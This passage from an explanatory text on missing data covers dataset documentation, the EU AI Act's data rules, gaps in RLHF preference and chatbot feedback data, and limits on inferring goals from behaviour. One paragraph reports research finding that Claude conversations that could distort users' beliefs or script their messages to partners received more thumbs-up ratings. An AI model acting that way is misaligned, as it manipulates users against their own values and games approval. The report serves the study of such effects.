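An analyst can use the same records to test a prediction tool. The analyst could take the 900 defendants the lenient judge released, use the tool to pick the 300 with the highest predicted risk, and treat them as jailed. This leaves 600 people, as many as the strict judge released, and all of their outcomes are on record. If 45 of them reoffended, compared with 60 of those the strict judge released, using the tool would have prevented more offences with the same number of people released.

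This approach does not help with the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed, so the analyst cannot test a tool that would release any of them. Extending a straight line through the two judges' results to a judge who releases everyone would put total reoffending at 19.6%, assuming the last 100 people would reoffend at the same 34% rate as the previous 300. The rate has already risen from 10% to 34% as release became more common, so the true figure could well be higher.

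The comparison can also fail if the judges differ in more than leniency. If the lenient judge is harsher than the other on drug cases and milder on theft, the two judges release different kinds of people, and the 34% no longer describes a definite group. If one judge orders curfews, that judge's defendants may behave differently after release, and even the range of 16.2% to 26.2% may be wrong. Assigning cases at random does not rule out either problem.

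Courts usually learn of a new offence only if police make an arrest. If police stop group A more often than group B for the same minor conduct, released defendants from group A may have more arrests even if both groups behave identically. Comparing outcomes across judges cannot remove this error, because the same police make the arrests recorded for every judge's defendants.

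## Surveys of dataset documentation and the legal duty to look for gaps

A court's file doesn't show that police stopped one group more readily than another, but the people who compiled the file may know this and can tell later users in the dataset's documentation. Several researchers have designed templates for such documentation, and others have surveyed how people fill them in. European Union law will soon require some developers to do part of this work.

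### What the templates cover

The best-known template is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 in *Datasheets for Datasets*. One question, "Is any information missing from individual instances?", is about missing values, since an instance is usually one row. Creators should explain each gap, but they can leave out anything they removed on purpose. Another question is about missing records. If the dataset is a sample from a larger set, creators should say whether it represents that set and how they checked.

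The benefits office could answer both questions honestly without mentioning housing. It would report that the need field is blank for 500 of its 1,000 claimants because they missed an appointment, and that every claimant has a row. Gebru and colleagues also ask whether anything about how the data were collected might affect future uses. A thoughtful manager could mention housing there, but would have to think of it unprompted.

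In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, a template for documenting language data. The template has a fixed list of characteristics for dataset creators to report about their speakers and annotators (the people who label the data), which includes age, gender, race, native language and socioeconomic status. Creators who never asked about socioeconomic status have to write "unknown", so readers can see that it is missing. This works only for characteristics that the template's designers thought to include.

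A third template is the dataset card on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models and datasets. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) lists the card's five sections and 17 subsections. One subsection is for describing "the fields present in the dataset", and others are for known biases and other limitations. No subsection is for fields that the creators considered and left out, though creators might mention them when explaining why the dataset exists.

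### What dataset creators write down

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, first published in 2023, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked what users can learn from a dataset's download page. They looked for 39 kinds of information on the pages of 25 of the most popular datasets from each of four repositories. The table gives the share of pages that included each of six of these kinds.

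| Information on the download page | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UC Irvine | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the data for | 92% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 95% |
| Missing values | 0% | 12% | 100% | 88% | 50% |
| How to split the data for training and testing | 92% | 8% | 12% | 12% | 31% |
| Uses the creators advise against | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Other possible ways to sample, clean or label the data | 0% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
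| Likely effects on the people described | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Half of the pages had some information about missing values, but the share ranged from none on Hugging Face to all on OpenML. Rondina and colleagues found that many kinds of information were common where a repository's form had a place for them and almost absent elsewhere. The type of data probably matters too, since OpenML's datasets are mostly tables, while a collection of news articles has few cells that could be empty.

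The researchers recorded only whether the information was there, without judging its quality, so a count of missing values would probably have been enough, even with no explanation for them.

Only two of the 100 pages had information for the row on other ways to sample, clean or label the data, which is the row closest to a record of rejected choices. Of the 38 datasets about people, two had information about whether those people had consented.

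Creators may have explained more in a research paper than on the download page. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) examined papers, datasheets, websites and blog posts for 114 datasets that include human voices. It used 143 indicators, each phrased as a question, such as whether a document mentions that the people recorded gave consent. The possible answers were "not applicable", "no", "yes" and "yes with evidence or justification". Even with this wider search, it found documentation covering consent, privacy and harmful content for only a few datasets.

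Creators who recorded people directly or recruited them online were more likely to cover these subjects than those who scraped recordings from the web. Scrapers never meet the speakers, so they may have little to report about who would have refused or what those people would have said. Hutiri and colleagues also stress that a "yes" means only that the documentation includes the information, and that someone still has to judge the dataset itself.

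In two surveys of Hugging Face, the share of datasets with documentation rose slightly as the platform grew. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found dataset cards with some content for 28.5% of the platform's 6,758 datasets in July 2022. By March 2023 the number of datasets had more than tripled, to 24,065, and Yang and colleagues found such cards for 30.9% of them. These 7,433 datasets accounted for 95% of all downloads.

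Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had text in all five sections of the template, compared with 7.9% of datasets with cards but no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or creators may take more trouble over datasets they expect to be popular, and these counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A dataset card with text in every section can still contain very little about gaps. In the 100 most popular cards, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up 2.1% of the words. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 321 cards and found that only 9% of the headings in that section had any content under them, compared with 68% in the dataset description.

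Some creators did use the section well. Yang and colleagues quote one who warned that women were fewer than half of the speakers in most languages, which is an imbalance in a recorded field. They quote another who explained that collecting posts by keyword had restricted what the dataset could contain, which is a problem of missing records.

Creators also add sections that the template lacks when they see a need. A third of the cards had one on how to use the data. Users may demand such instructions because they might not be able to load the data without them. They may be less likely to ask what the data leaves out, such as a housing column, because they can load the file without knowing that.

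All these counts describe documentation from 2024 or earlier, and Hugging Face has grown a lot since then. They are better evidence of what creators tend to leave out than of how common each omission is today.

### The duty in Article 10

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants and tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 10 covers the data used to develop these systems. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text.

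Training, validation and testing data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as error-free and complete as possible for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties, where applicable, for the groups of people the system is intended to be used on. Developers can combine datasets to meet these requirements, so the benefits office could fill a gap by linking its file to a housing register.

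The Article sets no numerical threshold for what is sufficient. Suppose the benefits office uses its 500 recorded answers to train a tool that predicts who needs help. These answers match the full list of claimants by sex but include too few people in unstable housing. Because the office will use the tool on those people, a regulator could reasonably find the data insufficient. But the regulator would first need a reason to suspect that housing mattered, and the file would not provide one.

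Developers must also identify "relevant data gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance with this Regulation" and work out how to address them. The word "gaps" is broad enough to include a column nobody created, so this duty can cover more than the datasheet's question about missing information. However, it is limited to gaps that prevent compliance, so a developer who already believes the data are representative enough has little reason to search for one.

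Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", a less conspicuous duty that may prove more useful. For the benefits tool, one assumption would be that claimants who missed the appointment need help as often as similar claimants who attended. For the American hospital software that predicted patients' costs, it would be that cost is a fair measure of need. Once a developer writes down such an assumption, a doctor or caseworker can challenge it from experience, even without the missing data.

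These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The main reasons legislators gave were that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up the bodies that will check compliance. A system already on the market before those dates is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

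### Permission to use sensitive data

The AI Act makes an exception to the EU ban on processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, so that developers can detect bias. The 2026 amendments moved this exception from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a, which developers can already use to prepare for duties that take effect later.

The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* allows such processing only when it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and sets six conditions:

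- No other data would do the job, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects people's identities.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
- The developer's records explain why the processing was necessary.

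Two of these protections make outside checks harder. Some companies have considered letting a trusted outside body hold the sensitive answers, which seems difficult to reconcile with the ban on sharing. Once a developer has deleted the answers, a later auditor can't use them to repeat the test.

The amendments also extended the permission from developers of high-risk systems to the organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. Legislators argued that harmful bias can arise there too, for example in tools that score applications for public permits. The permission does not require those it newly covers to check for bias, so a company among them can still choose not to.

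In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported. The final text kept the words "strictly necessary". EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards on sensitive data.

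This dispute makes little difference for many uncollected fields, because the sensitive categories do not include housing, income or caring for a relative. The benefits office could ask about housing under the ordinary rules for personal data. Where a field is sensitive, the permission lets a developer process people's answers but gives people no new reason to answer or to be truthful.

### Who will define "sufficiently representative"

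*Standardised bias?*, an analysis of the Act, points out that Article 10 leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. The law presumes that a developer who follows an official harmonised standard meets the requirements that standard covers. If the standard required developers to measure representativeness only on the fields a dataset already has, they could gain that presumption without looking for any others.

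The dataset standard, prEN 18284, is still a draft. It will define how to measure representativeness and completeness and will cover design choices and data collection, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. Its companion on bias, prEN 18283, is also unfinished, according to a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. A standard on quality management came out in 2026.

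James Davenport leads the group drafting the dataset standard, and his *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) describes the standard's state in June 2025. The outline places the duties on assumptions and gaps in a chapter on governance and planning, which is sensible because a team can easily add a field before it starts collecting data. The group was not standardising the permission to use sensitive data, partly because it lacked the expertise to turn phrases such as "strictly necessary" into technical rules. Davenport also asked for help with measures of bias.

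Outsiders may find it hard to influence these choices. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman pressed the Commission for more openness about how the standards are made. The Commission is also responsible for issuing guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and these guidelines could explain what counts as a gap.

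*18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that ETSI, a European standards organisation, released 18 metrics for the quality of AI data, and that tests on real datasets revealed privacy risks and gender bias.

### A record of rejected fields

A template could ask dataset creators which fields they considered but left out, and why. Public bodies often publish such reasons when they change a form, and other creators could do the same. The table below is an invented example for the benefits office.

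| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide which claimants to offer an adviser. We did not design the file to estimate how many claimants need one. |
| Who chose the fields | Two managers and a software supplier. We did not consult any claimants. |
| Fields we rejected | Housing security, to keep appointments under 20 minutes. Immigration status, because another agency might obtain the answers. |
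| Who could not answer | 500 of 1,000 claimants missed the appointment at which we ask about need. Caseworkers believe that many had moved. |
| What we assume | That people who missed the appointment need help as often as those who came. We have not tested this. |
| How wrong we could be | 32% of those who answered need help. Among all claimants, the share could be anywhere from 16% to 66%. |
| Next step | Visit 50 of the 500 people, chosen at random, by 31 March, and ask about housing as well as need. |

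An auditor would learn more from this entry than from the audit by sex, which the file passed. The entry identifies the missing column and suggests why it might matter by mentioning that many people had moved. It also gives reasons for the omission, which call for different remedies. If the office lacked time to ask everyone about housing, it can ask a small sample of claimants. Sampling would work poorly for immigration status, because everyone in the sample would still face the danger of being asked.

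The entry would not correct the 32% figure. The office would still need to make the 50 visits or find other new information to do that.

The office also could not list a field that nobody had thought of. If many people missed their appointments because they could not read the letters, but neither the managers nor the supplier had considered this, literacy would not appear among the rejected fields. A reader might then wrongly take the list as complete. The line on who chose the fields helps somewhat, because it tells the reader whose experience went into the list. Asking claimants which questions the form should have included would probably help more. The visitors could also ask an open question about why people missed the appointment, and the office could add what it learned to the entry. Documentation seldom gets this kind of correction. Rondina and colleagues checked 100 pages and found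 no erratum on any of them.

A common objection to such entries is that people will treat them as a formality. The surveys of Hugging Face support this objection, since creators left most of the sections on biases and limitations empty even though the platform's template supplied the headings. A legal duty might produce more text without more thought, since a company could paste "we considered all relevant fields" into every file it produces.

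The wording of a question can make stock answers harder to give. "Are there any gaps?" is easy to answer with "none known". A request to name the fields a team rejected, with the date and reason for each, is harder to deflect, and a reader can check the answer against early drafts of the form. Hutiri and colleagues' distinction between a plain "yes" and a "yes" with evidence serves a similar purpose. A developer also has more reason to be careful if someone with the power to investigate may ask about the entry. Developers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation for the authorities, and bodies that enforce equality law will be able to obtain it through those authorities when they need it for their work.

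That same prospect may make companies less candid. A note that a team considered recording disability and decided against it could later become evidence in a discrimination case, so a cautious lawyer might advise the team to write nothing. Regulators could reduce this fear by counting an honest entry in the company's favour, but they could hardly promise to ignore the entry if the omission had harmed people.

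A repository could easily test whether the question is worth asking by adding it to the upload form for a random half of its new datasets, then surveying users on whether the answers changed what they did with the data.

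## What preference and feedback datasets record about people's values

Companies that build chatbots also choose what to record when they ask people which answers are better. Many language models learn from these records what people want, so failing to collect a fact can affect what a model learns to favour.

### From comparisons to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic method, known as RLHF, in three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. Developers now combine RLHF with other kinds of training, such as practice on problems whose answers a program can check, but it remains the main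 way to teach preferences that are hard to write down as rules.

The usual reward model turns two scores into the chance that a person would choose answer A over answer B:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Answer A has a 50% chance of being chosen when the two answers' scores are equal, and a 73% chance when its score is 1 point higher. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Because only the difference between scores matters, a choice between two good answers looks the same in the data as a choice between two bad ones.

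### What a row leaves out

Anthropic's public dataset hh-rlhf has about 170,000 rows, with one column for the conversation containing the chosen answer and another for the conversation containing the rejected one. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the preference datasets that researchers study typically include the prompt (what the user wrote), the competing answers and the choice, often the time, and sometimes a number that identifies the rater.

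In one hh-rlhf conversation, a user says he wants to rob his dentist, and the model replies that this is a bad idea and a crime. If a rater preferred that reply to a curt refusal, the row would not show whether she was thinking of the dentist, liked the plain wording or was following her employer's instructions. It also would not show how much better she found the reply. She might have preferred a reply that asked whether the user was short of money, but she could choose one only if a model had written it. The row would also include no judgment from the dentist, who had the most to lose.

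Developers could fill some of these gaps by adding columns to the dataset. Some ask raters how much better the chosen answer is, and Lambert covers a training method that uses this margin. Without the margin, strong preferences count no more than weak ones. If six raters slightly prefer A for its friendly tone and four strongly prefer B because A gives dangerous advice, the reward model will score A about 0.4 higher. Developers would have to let raters write their own replies to learn about the missing one, and ask people other than the raters to learn the dentist's view.

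Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk discuss another uncollected field, the rater's condition. Datasets seldom record what a rater had just read, how long she had been working, or whether she had breaks and support. After hours of reading about abuse and self-harm, a rater might start to prefer more comforting answers. Suppose that raters would otherwise split evenly between two answers, that a fifth of all choices come from raters under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. Raters would then choose it 50% + 0.2 × 15 points = 53% of the time. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the 3-point difference.

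A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores the comforting answer about 0.12 higher. The final training step can enlarge this effect because it multiplies the odds of producing that answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference ratings in this way. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, a related job that the same contractors often staff. Researchers with rater IDs and timestamps could check whether choices drift during a shift, especially after distressing prompts. As with the song ratings, testing a reward model on held-out choices would not reveal the problem if the same strained raters made those choices.

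### Ratings from people with no settled opinion

The Slovenian survey let people answer "don't know". Raters who have to pick an answer or give a score don't have that option, so a missing opinion can enter the dataset as a recorded one.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets where the same person had rated identical or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were. The researchers counted a difference of 15 points or more on a 100-point scale as an inconsistency, and found one in 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms.

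One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, scoring it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistencies between ratings of identical material and judged that in 57% of them the person had no real preference. In another 32%, they thought the person had formed an opinion on the spot, as when someone gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations of why the scores differed.

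In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. Random noise would not be expected to push verdicts in one direction, but part of the pattern could come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The result is good evidence that the majority verdict depends on whose ratings are included, but it doesn't establish that the consistent raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

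Consistency checks miss raters who reliably apply a standard the developer didn't intend. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, and if the dataset doesn't record how they interpreted the word, their disagreement will appear as a difference in preference. Most widely used preference datasets can't even be checked for consistency, because the same person rarely rates the same answer twice.

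### Who rates a chatbot's answers

Paid raters have to answer, but ordinary users can ignore the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and they usually do. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found that 372 Google developers using an AI coding assistant rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of a public website that reviews research papers with AI voted on 690 of 27,587 comments, or 2.5%.

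Some people don't give feedback because they don't know they can. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users. Of those who explained why they had not submitted feedback, 34.6% were unaware of the option and 26.9% lacked the time or interest.

The people who do respond may be unusually pleased or unusually annoyed, depending on the service. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify emotion in the Google developers' messages, and labeled about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) suggests that satisfied users often just end the conversation, which could explain the imbalance. On the paper-review website, however, 407 votes were positive and 283 negative. An analyst who assumed complaints always dominate would correct that website's figures in the wrong direction.

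Even a sincere rating records only what the user thought at the time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values, such as when Claude scripted their messages to a partner. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later expressed regret about sending messages Claude had drafted, but the rating data do not record such changes of mind. The comparison also covers only people who chose to leave feedback, so it may not describe users in general.

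Conversation logs, which some researchers use instead of ratings, also have gaps. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares two large public collections. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from people who visited a website to test models against each other, and WildChat comes from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their conversations. Anyone unwilling to share a conversation about their health or debts would be missing from WildChat.

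Developers can also have a language model judge every answer, so that none goes unrated. But the model may not know what the user knew. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers that a model revised with and without the user's feedback. Revisions made with feedback were significantly more likely to fix the problem. When only the revision made with feedback fixed it, model judges frequently preferred the revision made without feedback.

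### Inverse propensity weighting

Statisticians have a standard correction for uneven response. If a rating had a probability p of being recorded, they count it 1/p times, so a rating with a 5% chance stands for 20 conversations. This is called inverse propensity weighting, and with N conversations the formula is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ (rating / p), summed over the recorded ratings

Weighting each conversation by 1/p, where p is its probability of entering the data, makes every conversation count p × 1/p = 1 time on average.

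Suppose the benefits office adds a chatbot to its website. The chatbot has 1,000 conversations, 800 about forms and 200 about debt, and 650 of the users are satisfied. The table shows the ratings the office would collect in two cases.

| | Forms | Debt | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied users | 600 | 50 | 650 |
| Thumbs up and down if only the topic affects who rates | 30 up, 10 down | 10 up, 30 down | 40 up, 40 down |
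| Thumbs up and down if dissatisfied users rate more often | 24 up, 24 down | 5 up, 45 down | 29 up, 69 down |

In the first case, 5% of people who ask about forms leave a rating, compared with 20% of people who ask about debt. Half of the ratings are positive, well below the true 65%. The office can see both response rates in its logs, so it counts each rating about forms 20 times and each rating about debt 5 times. The positive ratings then represent 30 × 20 + 10 × 5 = 650 satisfied users, the correct number.

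In the second case, dissatisfied users are three times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied users with the same topic. The office can still calculate only one response rate per topic, 6% for forms and 25% for debt, so it estimates 24/0.06 + 5/0.25 = 420 satisfied users, or 42%. Satisfied users' actual chances of leaving a rating are 4% for forms and 10% for debt, which would give the correct total of 24/0.04 + 5/0.10 = 650. The method would work if the office knew p, but p now depends on whether each user was satisfied, and the office doesn't know that for people who left no rating.

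The method also fails when p is zero. Suppose 100 further conversations end with the chatbot passing the user to an adviser, and the rating buttons disappear before anyone can click them. There are no ratings to weight, and 1/0 is undefined. Even with the correct p for everyone else, the office could conclude only that between 59% and 68% of the 1,100 users were satisfied. Very small values of p also cause trouble, because a rating with a p of 0.1% would count 1,000 times and a single click could dominate the result.

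In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested the method on simulated feedback. They took a public set of answers that GPT-4 had scored, counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfaction, and grouped the prompts into 18 topics. The true satisfaction rate was 62.5%. They then hid most of the labels. The chance of a rating varied by topic and, in some runs, by satisfaction. The table gives the error of each estimate in percentage points.

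| How much likelier dissatisfied users were to respond, at most | Plain average | Inverse propensity weighting by topic | Model with assumptions about response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 times | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Weighting gave almost exact estimates when only the topic affected whether users responded, but was badly wrong when their satisfaction also affected it. For each topic, the analyst has two useful counts, the number of ratings and the number of positive ones, but three unknowns: the satisfaction rate and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The benefits office's 24 positive and 24 negative ratings about forms are consistent with 600 satisfied users, but equally consistent with 400 if 6% of all users respond, whether satisfied or not.

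The model in the last column does better because it starts with rough assumptions about the two response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan say that any company can estimate these from its feedback channel. That is doubtful, because a company sees how many people clicked each button but not how many users were satisfied. The test also favoured the model. The model assumed that typically about 7% of satisfied users respond, and the simulation drew each topic's basic response rate from a range of 2% to 12%, which averages 7%. A company whose users behave differently could start from the wrong figure and have no way to tell.

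The test was also missing data, because the researchers dropped the 49% of answers that the program sorting prompts into topics could not place. Their estimates therefore don't cover unusual requests.

### Learning from what users copy

A company can record what users do, such as copying an answer, instead of asking them for ratings. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study how to train a reward model on such actions. They assume that a user copies an answer only if they both like it and are inclined to copy it. A user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have liked it but only read it. People often copy a useful fact, for example, but rarely copy a reply in casual conversation.

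For each answer, the ImplicitRM method estimates the probability that the user liked it and the probability that the user would copy it if they liked it. It uses these to count each uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked in training. If the estimates imply a 30% chance that the user liked an uncopied answer, that answer counts as 30% liked and 70% disliked.

The researchers tested the method on three public datasets in which every answer had a score. They turned the scores into likes and dislikes, hid them, and simulated which of the liked answers users would copy. They then checked the trained reward models against the complete labels. The table shows how much of the variation in those labels each method explained, where 1 is perfect.

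| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Weighting helped little because it required the researchers to treat uncopied answers as disliked. ImplicitRM outperformed all 15 other methods on this measure, but it explained less than a third of the variation on HelpSteer. Language models trained with its scores also gave safer answers on three tests than models trained with scores from four rival methods.

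Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated chances are correct. A company could not check this condition from its logs alone. If users copy 20% of a certain kind of answer, they may like 40% of those answers and copy half of the ones they like, or like 80% and copy a quarter. The Yahoo researchers had ratings of randomly chosen songs to settle the same question. A chatbot company would need similar data, which it could collect by asking a random sample of users what they thought.

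### Auditing a dataset for values

Auditors can't tell which of people's values are missing from a dataset unless they know which values it was supposed to capture. Researchers seldom specify this. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. It also found that 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and 91% did not identify any group of people whose values a model should follow. Only 29 papers gave the number of raters, which was usually fewer than 100.

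Smart and colleagues searched for papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited any of four influential studies, sorted them by number of citations, and kept those that dealt seriously with values. The figures therefore describe well-known work in one tradition. They also depend on the reviewers' judgement. Reviewers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values and only 64% of the time on the size of the rater pool. The review also reports that 77% of the papers with human raters omitted the number of raters. This is inconsistent with 29 papers giving the number, since that would require about 126 papers with human raters. The finding that most papers don't define values is more reliable than the exact percentages.

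In *Value Imprint* (2024), Obi, Pant and colleagues attempted a direct audit. They drew up seven classes of values from articles in nine academic journals, mostly in philosophy. Five researchers then assigned one class to each of 6,501 examples from hh-rlhf. They labelled 37% as information seeking and 31% as wisdom and knowledge. The other classes were duty and accountability (10%), civility and tolerance (8%), empathy and helpfulness (6%), well-being and peace (6%), and justice and human or animal rights (3%).

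The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on three whole datasets. The table gives the shares for the two largest classes and the smallest.

| Class | hh-rlhf, chosen | hh-rlhf, rejected | WebGPT Comparisons | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

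Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets lean towards useful information and contain too little about justice and other social values. The counts support a narrower version of this conclusion. In WebGPT Comparisons, 0.04% is about 8 of the 19,578 examples, far too few to teach a model much about rights. The exact number is uncertain because the program chose the right class for only 84% of the 500 examples that people checked.

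The counts are much weaker evidence about what raters valued. The chosen and rejected columns contain each class in almost the same proportion, although a reward model learns only from the differences between the columns. The proportions are probably similar because both columns contain the same question, which largely determines the class. For example, the question of which branch of the US military is largest counts as wisdom and knowledge whichever answer the rater picks. For WebGPT Comparisons, the researchers classified each question with the first of its two answers, so the rater's choice did not affect the count.

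A high count for a value can include examples that express its opposite. In one hh-rlhf example, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen answer plays along with a joke about redefining the word "woman". The researchers classed this example as civility and tolerance, so a tally of classes would count it as an instance of tolerance. They cite it as a reason to audit such data before training.

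A low count is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean either that raters care little about justice or that few prompts gave them a reason to think about it. A developer could test this by writing 500 prompts about evictions, arrests and unfair dismissals, with answers that differ in how they treat the people involved, and recording which answers raters choose and why.

Relabelling the existing examples would not answer that question. The program has to put every example into one of the seven classes, so it could find a value outside them only if someone first added a class for it. If a rater judged answers by whether they respected her religion's mourning customs, her examples would get one of the seven labels rather than a blank or an error.

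## Whether unrecorded values can be inferred from recorded ones

When a rater judges answers by her religion's mourning customs, the dataset records her choices but has no column for those customs. A developer could try to infer what raters wanted from the choices they made.

### From behaviour to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do, by searching for a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) that would explain their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total score. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of the inverse method. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety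 and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

The method assumes that people act to get what they want. Since people in the same recorded situation often choose differently, economists' versions include influences that the person choosing knows about and the observer doesn't, and treat them as random. This can give misleading results if those influences are related to the recorded facts. If drivers avoid a hilly road because of a dangerous junction, and the data have no column for junctions, an observer using the model may conclude that the drivers dislike hills.

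Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour even if people are rational, and identifying the right one is harder if people make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can learn about a person's goals without knowing how rational the person is. They treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a "planner", the decision habits that turn the goal into actions. For example, if a claimant misses every appointment at the benefits office, at least four explanations fit.

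| His goal | His decision habits |
|---|---|
| To get help | He means to go but loses track of dates |
| To avoid the office | He does whatever best serves his goal |
| To attend every appointment | He does whatever worst serves his goal |
| Anything at all | He stays at home whatever his goal is |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any behaviour and any goal, some set of decision habits would lead a person with that goal to behave that way. The proof is one line long, because one can always imagine a person who would behave that way whatever they wanted. Observing someone in more situations wouldn't help identify their goal, since the proof holds even if the observer knows what that person would do in every situation.

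The third and fourth explanations seem absurd, but preferring simple explanations doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation is enough to work out the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. A few extra lines of code turn that description into an absurd explanation, such as "he has no goal and simply does these things" or "his only goal is to do exactly what he does", so the absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing both the goal and the habits of a sensible explanation also adds very little code, so we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

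The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones. A sensible explanation must specify the size of every human bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for wine or chocolate. Even if they are wrong, a sensible explanation could be only slightly shorter than the absurd ones.

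This result resembles the equal-fit theorem of Molenberghs and colleagues. In both cases, the observer sees only the combined result of two hidden parts. With missing data, the parts are people's answers and the process that hides some of them; with behaviour, they are goals and decision habits. A change in one part can exactly offset a change in the other, so a good fit doesn't show that the model of either part is right.

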